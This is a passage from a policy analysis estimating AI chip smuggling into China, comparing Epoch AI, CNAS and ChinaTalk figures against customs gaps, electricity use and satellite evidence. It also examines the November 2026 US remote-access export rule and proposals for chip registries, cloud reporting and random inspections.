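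The upper bound can be useful even when the lower one is zero. In the third row, the hidden stock is at most 80,000 H100e. A stock of that size would need about five weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. In the last row, the upper bound is 300,000 H100e, which could perform the same computation in about ten days, so the bound provides little reassurance about a single run. Each additional chip that inspectors count themselves lowers that bound by one.

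Unlike in a confidence interval, the true value is not necessarily more likely to lie near the middle of these ranges than near the ends, and more data of the same kind will not narrow them. To narrow them, an analyst needs a new source or a good reason to think that less could have been falsified. If declarations are hard to falsify, for example, it may be justified to allow for 10 percent of them being false rather than 50 percent. Even Tørsløv and colleagues' lowest estimate showed a large amount of shifted profit, but a hidden computing project is unlikely to stand out as clearly.

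If the invented country also makes chips, the upper bound has to include them. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and foreign companies have sold the country 600,000 stacks. That is enough for at most 100,000 chips. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the last upper bound rises from 300,000 to 400,000 H100e. If the country also makes its own memory, foreign sales no longer limit its chip production, and the analyst needs other evidence of what its factories can produce.

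Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster in the world. They start with the world total of chips, subtract those with known owners, and then subtract much of the rest because they judge that researchers could trace it. About a million chips remain. This limit holds only if the total is complete and the known owners are hiding nothing. It is also probably far above the size of any real hidden cluster, because the untraced chips are likely to belong to many different owners. After considering satellite images, electricity use and other evidence, they conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that someone is actively concealing. A facility at the upper end of that range could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

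## Checking the totals against detected cases and electricity

Several researchers have tried to estimate how many restricted chips smugglers have taken into China. Prosecutors and journalists have documented some of the shipments, so analysts can compare the estimates with known cases, as well as with customs data and electricity use.

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It covers chips that entered China by the end of 2025 and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

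### Diversion and resale

The diversion estimate starts from a list of cases alleged in indictments and news reports.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Epoch AI's total (entries are rounded) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the total, and both are uncertain. The Megaspeed entry is the disputed 50,000 chips from Nvidia's audit, so Epoch AI lets the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000. For Super Micro, it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers. It also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 percent accurate overall. In simplified form, the calculation is:

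**Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of all diversion that has been discovered. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate starts from the grey market inside China:

**Smuggled chips = vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips that pass through vendors**

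For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which imply sales of 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which brings the total to 143,000. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

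The weakest input is the number of chips per vendor, which comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The news reports they collected suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range. They extended the range upwards because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. At the bottom of the range, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year.

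The estimate therefore depends on a few very large dealers. At least one seems to exist, since the Financial Times reported that a reseller called Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of chips over a few months in 2025. At the prices Epoch AI uses for that period, this would be nearly 10,000 chips.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates in a weighted average that gives more weight to the diversion estimate, because indictments often include specific quantities. The result is a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing at the time and roughly a third of the computing inside China.

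### Whether the two estimates are independent

Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale cases. They account for about 9,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the diversion list, so removing them would hardly change the diversion estimate. But they include the deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that Grunewald and Fist used to justify a higher volume per vendor. If those deals were misreported, the resale estimate would change much more than the diversion estimate.

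A larger overlap may exist between the Super Micro case and the Financial Times investigation, which reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100e. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers, and according to the Super Micro indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May of that year. Nobody has established how many servers are counted in both.

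Overlap between the two lists doesn't cause double counting, because Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them. If the lists were independent, their overlap could be used to estimate the detection rate. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch has tags. If a quarter of the chips that reporters found on sale in China also appeared in investigations of exporters, the detection rate for diversion would be about a quarter. Epoch AI's lists can't be used this way, because the five known overlaps mostly seem to be single news reports that described both ends of a deal, and the overlap with the Financial Times figure could be anywhere from zero to all 44,000 H100e.

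The averaging also makes the combined range too narrow. The diversion range starts at 180,000 H100e and the resale range at 230,000, yet the combined range starts at 290,000 because the simulation rarely draws a very low value for both estimates at once. That is reasonable only if their errors are unrelated. But both estimates depend on the same kind of journalism and on similar guesses about which chips smugglers prefer. If fewer of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells than Epoch AI assumes, both estimates are too high. The true lower end is probably closer to 200,000 H100e.

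### How the detection rate changes the result

Epoch AI assumes a median detection rate of 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (one of its notes gives 10 to 60). The estimate draws partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

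The comparison with tax evasion is only a rough guide. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing taxpayers at random, but no government audits a random sample of chip buyers. Seizures can't be used to estimate the share that goes undetected either. Malaysia's two seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million in total, while the Super Micro indictment covers a hundred times as much because investigators could reconstruct past sales from records.

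The table shows how much the assumption matters. It uses a simplified version of Epoch AI's method and does not reproduce Epoch AI's published results. The middle column counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others, then reduces the sum by 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reports. That leaves about 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling.

| Detection rate | All allegations true | Allegations discounted | Discounted, without Megaspeed |
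|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 | 430,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 300,000 | 210,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 | 130,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 10 to 80 percent divides every estimate by eight. In the middle column, this change alone covers almost all of Epoch AI's range for diversion. Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000 H100e is too strong. When allegations are discounted, any detection rate above 50 percent gives a total below 300,000, and Epoch AI's own 90 percent range starts slightly below that figure.

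Evidence that emerged after April makes a very high detection rate less likely. Grunewald relays a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, moving about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. If it is accurate, all the shipments took place by the end of 2025, and they overlap with Epoch AI's list only in Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, the list would grow from 157,000 chips to about 347,000. In April, it could then have contained at most 45 percent of the diverted chips. However, the report is hearsay about one person, and the overlap could be larger.

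Smaller cases also continue to appear. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have detained people in a case involving the company Albatron. Each new case raises the known total, but some of the chips involved may have moved after 2025, the last year Epoch AI covers.

### What the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates share

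Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but well within its range. The table gives medians and 90 percent ranges in H100e. Epoch AI's yearly medians do not add up exactly to its median for the whole period.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
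| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

In their CNAS model, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000 H100e because around a third of the chips in the model were older A100s. For the first year of its own estimate, ChinaTalk used the same 140,000 but counted every chip as one H100e.

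For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to the CNAS one that included the Financial Times report and the Super Micro case. Its median rose by 30 percent from 240,000 H100e after the Super Micro news. Epoch AI also uses the report and the case, and its resale estimate takes the CNAS ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and their usual sales. Much of the remaining difference comes from the chip mix, since Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

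The three estimates share so many inputs that they are closer to successive versions of one calculation than to three separate measurements. An error in the CNAS range for sales per vendor would make all three wrong in the same direction, but it would not affect Epoch AI's diversion estimate.

Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, and the quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They consider these data patchy and suspect that some listings were fake or for counterfeit goods.

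An official Chinese total would be a more independent check. In a comment on ChinaTalk's article, a reader cites a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of 460,000 for legal imports and 904,000 for Chinese-made chips leaves about 240,000 H100e, roughly half of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate.

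But ChinaTalk's ranges for legal and domestic chips allow a residual anywhere from slightly below zero to 650,000. Owners of smuggled chips may also have left them out of whatever survey produced the official total.

### Converting the customs gap into chips

Customs data provide evidence that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. To compare that gap with the smuggling estimates, an analyst has to assume which chips were in the servers and what they cost.

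The table uses prices implied by cases in Epoch AI's list. It assumes that every missing server contained restricted chips.

| Assumed chips and prices | Cost per H100e | H100e in $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s | $25,000 | 128,000 |
| Half B200s, half H100s | $17,700 | 180,000 |
| 80% B200s | $15,300 | 209,000 |
| Half B200s, at twice the normal price | $35,400 | 90,000 |

With an even mix of B200s and H100s at normal prices, the gap equals 180,000 H100e, or 27 percent of Epoch AI's median. The last row applies if importers declared grey-market prices, which Epoch AI says can be up to twice the manufacturer's price.

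This gap is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, and would have contradicted it only if it had been several times larger or had not existed. Malaysia is only one of several routes, so the gap should be smaller than the total, but nobody knows by how much. If the true total were 290,000 H100e, 62 percent of it would have come through Malaysia. If it were 1.6 million, 11 percent would have. Both shares are believable, so the gap does not help to choose between the two totals.

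The gap may also contain chips already in the case list. Megaspeed's data centres are partly in Malaysia, so any of its chips that went to China may be among the missing exports. Adding the two figures would then count those chips twice. The gap could also come from origin rules and goods in transit, in which case its similarity to the other estimates would be a coincidence.

### Power for OBON's servers

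Electricity can show whether a buyer could have used the chips it bought:

**Power needed = chips × power per chip × facility overhead**

The overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Grunewald applies this kind of check to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

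The table reconstructs the calculation with the prices above and Epoch AI's power figures. It assumes that a B200 draws as much power as a chip in a GB200 rack, about 2,090 watts including the chip's share of the other server equipment. It also assumes that overhead multiplies the total by 1.1 to 1.7.

| Chips bought for $2.5 billion | Number | Average power per chip | Total without overhead | Total with overhead |
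|---|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 100,000 | 1,450 watts | 145 MW | 160–247 MW |
| Half B200s, half H100s | 80,000 | 1,770 watts | 142 MW | 156–241 MW |
| 80% B200s | 74,000 | 1,960 watts | 145 MW | 160–247 MW |

The chip mix hardly affects the result, because price and power use rise in similar proportions with newer chips. This makes the electricity check more robust than the conversion of the customs gap into H100e, where the mix changed the answer by more than half. The main uncertainties are the overhead and the price OBON paid.

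A little-known company would therefore have needed a large part of Thailand's data-centre capacity, most of which presumably already had other users. It is very unlikely that all the servers were running there. However, they could have been in storage, or OBON could have sold them to lawful buyers in other countries, so the electricity check is not evidence that they were shipped to China.

American prosecutors, who charged a Super Micro co-founder in March 2026, allege that the servers went to China. According to Epoch AI, their indictment identifies the buyer only as Company-1. It alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, but the only amount it gives for those shipments is $510 million, in April and May 2025. The charges over the $2.5 billion remain allegations. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) refers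 to both a Super Micro contractor's conviction and an indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers, so a court may have decided a smaller case.

Electricity could also expose a front company that does have a data centre. Grunewald and Fist list unusually low power use as a warning sign, along with a lack of customers and maintenance requests. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s but has sent 4,000 of them to China. If all 10,000 were running, the site should draw 16 to 25 megawatts, depending on overhead. The remaining 6,000 would draw 10 to 15 megawatts. An inspector could tell the difference only if the company claimed its chips were busy, because idle chips use less power.

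A single visit to a data centre is not enough to confirm that chips stay there. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house 2,400 H100s temporarily and fool any Nvidia inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later. If the chips had been running, their removal would have cut the site's power use by about 3.5 megawatts plus overhead, and a continuous record from the electricity company could have shown the drop.

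National electricity statistics are much less useful for finding chips once they are in China. The 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate would draw roughly one gigawatt, including overhead. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so the smuggled chips would account for less than 0.1 percent of the country's use.

### Finding data centres from above

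Satellite images can help find the largest sites, such as the one where OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, because construction on that scale is hard to hide. They are less useful for the concealed facilities of up to 100,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. BC Hydro's success in finding much smaller cannabis-growing sites is only partly encouraging, because it was looking for stolen power, and a hidden data centre that pays its bills would not create the same discrepancy.

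Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across several locations, so sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

Six sites with 5,000 H100s each could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, if the distance between them did not slow the work. Each would draw 8 to 12 megawatts, within the range of an ordinary data centre or a medium-sized factory. Satellite images might show the cooling equipment, and the electricity company would have a record of the power use, but neither would be enough to distinguish an AI site from a data centre that hosts websites. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power use could reliably reveal what chips are computing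 if a state were trying to disguise it. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

Smuggled chips may be even more scattered. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s draw less than one megawatt even with high overhead. Their owner can put the servers in a data centre that analysts already know about, where neither the building nor its electricity use would look unusual.

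## Reporting that would make the estimates more reliable

Chips scattered among ordinary data centres are hard to find from outside, but the companies that sold, installed and rented them out have records. Governments are starting to ask for some of these records. In November 2026, the United States extended its export controls on chips to cover the computing that foreign data centres sell.

### The American rule of November 2026

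The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers American export controls, added two licence requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19.

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will provide "significant" computing to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue serving them.

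Export controls had not covered these rentals before. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau decided in 2009 that cloud computing capacity fell outside its rules and confirmed this in 2014. Data-centre companies therefore had little reason to find out who owned their tenants.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. INF Tech's reported rental in Indonesia is more than seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's in Malaysia is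 more than a hundred times the threshold.

The other requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the shipper files a report. This exclusion applies only to the country licence, so Oracle could bring chips into Malaysia for its own use once the report is filed, but would need a licence to bring them in for ByteDance.

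| Record | Who prepares it | Who holds it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application for a data centre with Chinese customers | Exporter, or later the owner or operator | The bureau | Smaller rentals and customers from most other countries |
| Licence application for one of the five countries | Company making the shipment | The bureau | Chips that arrived before the rule |
| Report on a shipment to an American-owned user | Company making the shipment | The bureau | Chips that arrived before the rule |
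| Checks on who owns a customer | Exporters, data centres and chip factories | Mainly the companies themselves | Owners hidden behind false papers |

The bureau publishes separate instructions for the reports on American-owned users and warns that these instructions may change. The reports would be most useful for counting chips if they listed quantities, models and delivery addresses. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outside researchers cannot use them, and host governments can use them only if the bureau shares them.

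Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament on December 1 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He has asked the United States for a list of importers so that Malaysia can set up its own registry and check whether the chips later leave the country. Importers file customs declarations, but the codes they use also cover ordinary computers.

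The bureau's files will also be incomplete. Some tenants will leave instead of waiting for a licence, as Moonshot did when it dropped its Indonesian deal. Others may avoid applying because an application would draw attention to earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of those rentals contestable.

A tenant could also stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. The rule adds up computing across data centres that share resources over a network, so the ten sites would probably count as one if they trained a model together, but might not if they ran separate experiments.

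### Four ways to improve the data

The November rule was designed to control exports, so it leaves many gaps in the data needed for an estimate. Four kinds of reporting could fill some of these gaps.

| Improvement | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate customs codes for AI servers | The assumption about how many servers in a code are AI servers | False declarations, and anything after arrival |
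| Chip registry with serial numbers | Exports, retirements, unsold inventory and delivery dates | Who uses the chips, and chips nobody registered |
| Cloud reports by ultimate parent | The assumption that the company paying is the user | Use by the chips' owners, and tenants with hidden owners |
| Company reports by country | Host capacity and idle chips | Small companies, state projects and false reports |

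Separate customs codes for AI servers would probably be the cheapest change, because traders already file declarations. Analysts would no longer have to infer the AI share of server trade from average prices. The World Customs Organization normally revises the Harmonized System, the international list of customs codes, only about every five years, but a group of countries could agree sooner to add the same extra digits to their own codes. They would also need codes for accelerator cards and bare chips, or traders could avoid the server code by shipping servers in parts.

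A narrower code would also be easier for smugglers to avoid, and it might cover so few importers that statistical offices would withhold the figures to protect those companies' confidentiality. Customs officers would then have much better data, but outside analysts might have worse data than they do now.

A registry would record each chip's movements from factory to scrapyard. It would fill more of the gaps in the stock identity than any of the other three, and analysts could use it to track each quarter's deliveries until the chips were running. Governments already receive some of the necessary information. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) strengthened reporting on chip factories' newer customers.

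Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed the conditions for selling certain chips to China. The law firm Pillsbury says the rule caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the seller ships to users in the United States. Enforcing that cap requires a count of chips, which is a better basis for estimates than revenue divided by a guessed price.

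Cloud reports would have to cover all large tenants, not only Chinese ones, to show how much of a country's capacity foreigners use. They should give chip-hours as well as payments, because prices vary and some contracts are leases. They should also identify resellers such as Microsoft, so that nobody counts the same chips twice.

In company reports, each large company would list the chips it owns, rents from others, rents to others and keeps idle in each country. These are the terms of the use identity. The reports would need clear instructions, because an owner and a tenant could otherwise both report the same chip as theirs. Companies double-counted dividends in country-by-country tax reports when the rules were unclear.

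Company reports would be the easiest of the four to publish as national totals but the hardest to check without other data. A registry is better for finding missing chips and cloud reports for finding unreported tenants. An analyst with both could compare them.

### Matching the records of sellers, owners and tenants

Suppose sellers report delivering 10,000 chips to a country where owners report having 9,600. From the totals alone, an analyst knows only that 400 are missing. If each total had a 1 percent standard error, the detection limit would be about 460 chips.

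With serial numbers, the analyst can match the two lists chip by chip.

| What happened to the chips | On sellers' list | On owners' list |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers match | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Still in a dealer's warehouse | 240 | 0 |
| Faulty and replaced | 160 | 0 |
| Free replacements for the faulty chips | 0 | 160 |
| Exported, with a matching import record abroad | 200 | 0 |
| Moved in from an owner's data centre abroad | 0 | 160 |
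| No explanation | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,600 |

The lists differ on 1,040 chips, but their totals differ by only 400 because 720 missing chips and 320 extra ones partly cancel. Records account for all but 120 of the 1,040. Those 120 came in 15 servers, and the seller's invoice shows the buyer and the delivery address, so an investigator can ask the buyer where those servers are. There may be an innocent explanation, but the buyer can't attribute the discrepancy to statistical error.

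The same approach works for chip use. The owners say they rent out 6,000 chips to foreign tenants, while tenants report renting 5,500. Tenants from countries R and S sign their contracts through subsidiaries in country Q.

| Country | Owners' reports, by billing address | Owners' reports, by ultimate parent | Tenants' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Q | 2,800 | 0 | 0 |
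| R | 0 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| S | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |

When chips are counted by billing address, Q seems to have 2,800 unreported chips and R seems to have reported 2,300 that don't exist. When they are counted by ultimate parent, the whole discrepancy comes from S. The owners' contracts identify the tenant, so the remaining question is why that company filed no report. It might be too small to be required to file one, or it might have passed the chips on to someone else. If S were China and the chips were H100s, the rental would be below the threshold in the American rule, and the bureau might have no record of it.

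### What inspections would add

The serial numbers in a seller's and an owner's records can all match even when the chips are elsewhere, if the two collude or one government controls both records. Proposals for international verification would let inspectors check the records against the chips themselves.

A registry makes such inspections much more efficient, because inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing, then:

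**Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)^(number of chips checked)**

For a country with 100,000 registered chips, the numbers are:

| Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 4,700 | 63 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |

The detection limit for an audited country with 1 percent errors in its totals was 4,700. A random check of 63 chips would match that limit if inspectors could read the serial numbers reliably and owners had no time to move chips between sites. Short notice matters because smugglers have already tried to mislead visitors. One broker, for example, temporarily housed 2,400 H100s in Malaysia. The check would also turn up honest mistakes, so one missing chip would be a reason to check further but wouldn't prove a violation.

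Random checks can test a declared list of chips, but they cannot find chips left off it. To account for those, inspectors need supply-chain records, such as the past chip sales that the draft treaty on superintelligence relies on, or foreign companies' sales of high-bandwidth memory. These records would set an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden.

Even a complete chip registry would not show what the chips are used for. The entries for 29,000 H100s would be the same whether their owner used them to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Reports from cloud providers would help a little, because a tenant that rents the same chips day and night for three months and then leaves is more likely to be training a model. The reports would help less with large developers, which keep their chips for years and switch them between tasks.

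One exemption in the November rule already depends on knowing the workload. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) says that the data-centre licence doesn't apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, if someone files the required reports. ByteDance needs a lot of computing for its video apps, but the same chips could train a language model, and a registry could not reveal the change.

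To check workloads, inspectors would need more intrusive methods, such as taps on data-centre networks. Baker and colleagues, who propose these methods, acknowledge that some of the technology still has to be developed or tested. Until it is ready, inspectors would have to rely mostly on people and on the developer's own logs.

### Objections and replies

Companies would have to pay for much of this reporting. Tracing a tenant's ownership through several countries takes time and legal staff, and small cloud companies have less of both than Oracle does. The Bureau of Industry and Security addresses this by exempting some uses, such as recommender systems, that it considers less dangerous. Exporters also have some practice at tracing ownership, since the ultimate-parent test for chip shipments is older than the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the November rule formally repealed (Bureau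 of Industry and Security, 2026).

Governments could also offer incentives. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protection against diversion. A registry that covered only new chips would be cheaper still, but for several years it would leave out most of the chips in use.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A list of tenants is valuable to competitors, and a developer's computing by country could reveal its plans. Statistical offices protect similar information on foreign-controlled companies by publishing only totals, but in a country with two large tenants, each could subtract its own computing from the total to estimate the other's. Baker and colleagues aim for verification that keeps models and data secret. That may work for inspectors, but it doesn't help an outside analyst who wants to recalculate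 an estimate. Rival governments would also be unlikely to trust a registry that only one of them could see.

Malaysia's government has raised sovereignty concerns. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He has some reason for concern, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls under the American rule. But he objected to limits on investment, not to record-keeping, and his trade minister wants Malaysia to run a registry itself. Cotton likewise presents American help as support for Malaysian officials. A registry run by the host country seems more acceptable than one run from Washington, though other governments would want a way to check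 it.

The host also needs enough staff and expertise to use the records. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects and has told their operators not to do business with Megaspeed or six related companies on the American blacklist. An operator can check a customer's name against that list, but a new shell company will not be on it. Cotton therefore proposes that American officials help Malaysia screen the real owners of new data-centre companies. He also wants chip companies to add software that makes diversion harder. If the software confirmed a chip's location, inspectors could make fewer visits, but they would still have to check older chips and chips whose owners had disabled the software.

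Giving Malaysia the list of importers it has requested would be an inexpensive first step. Malaysia's export permits already cover American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. If the United States also supplied serial numbers, Malaysian officials could match each chip on a permit with its arrival, and ask the owners of the other imported chips to show that they still have them.
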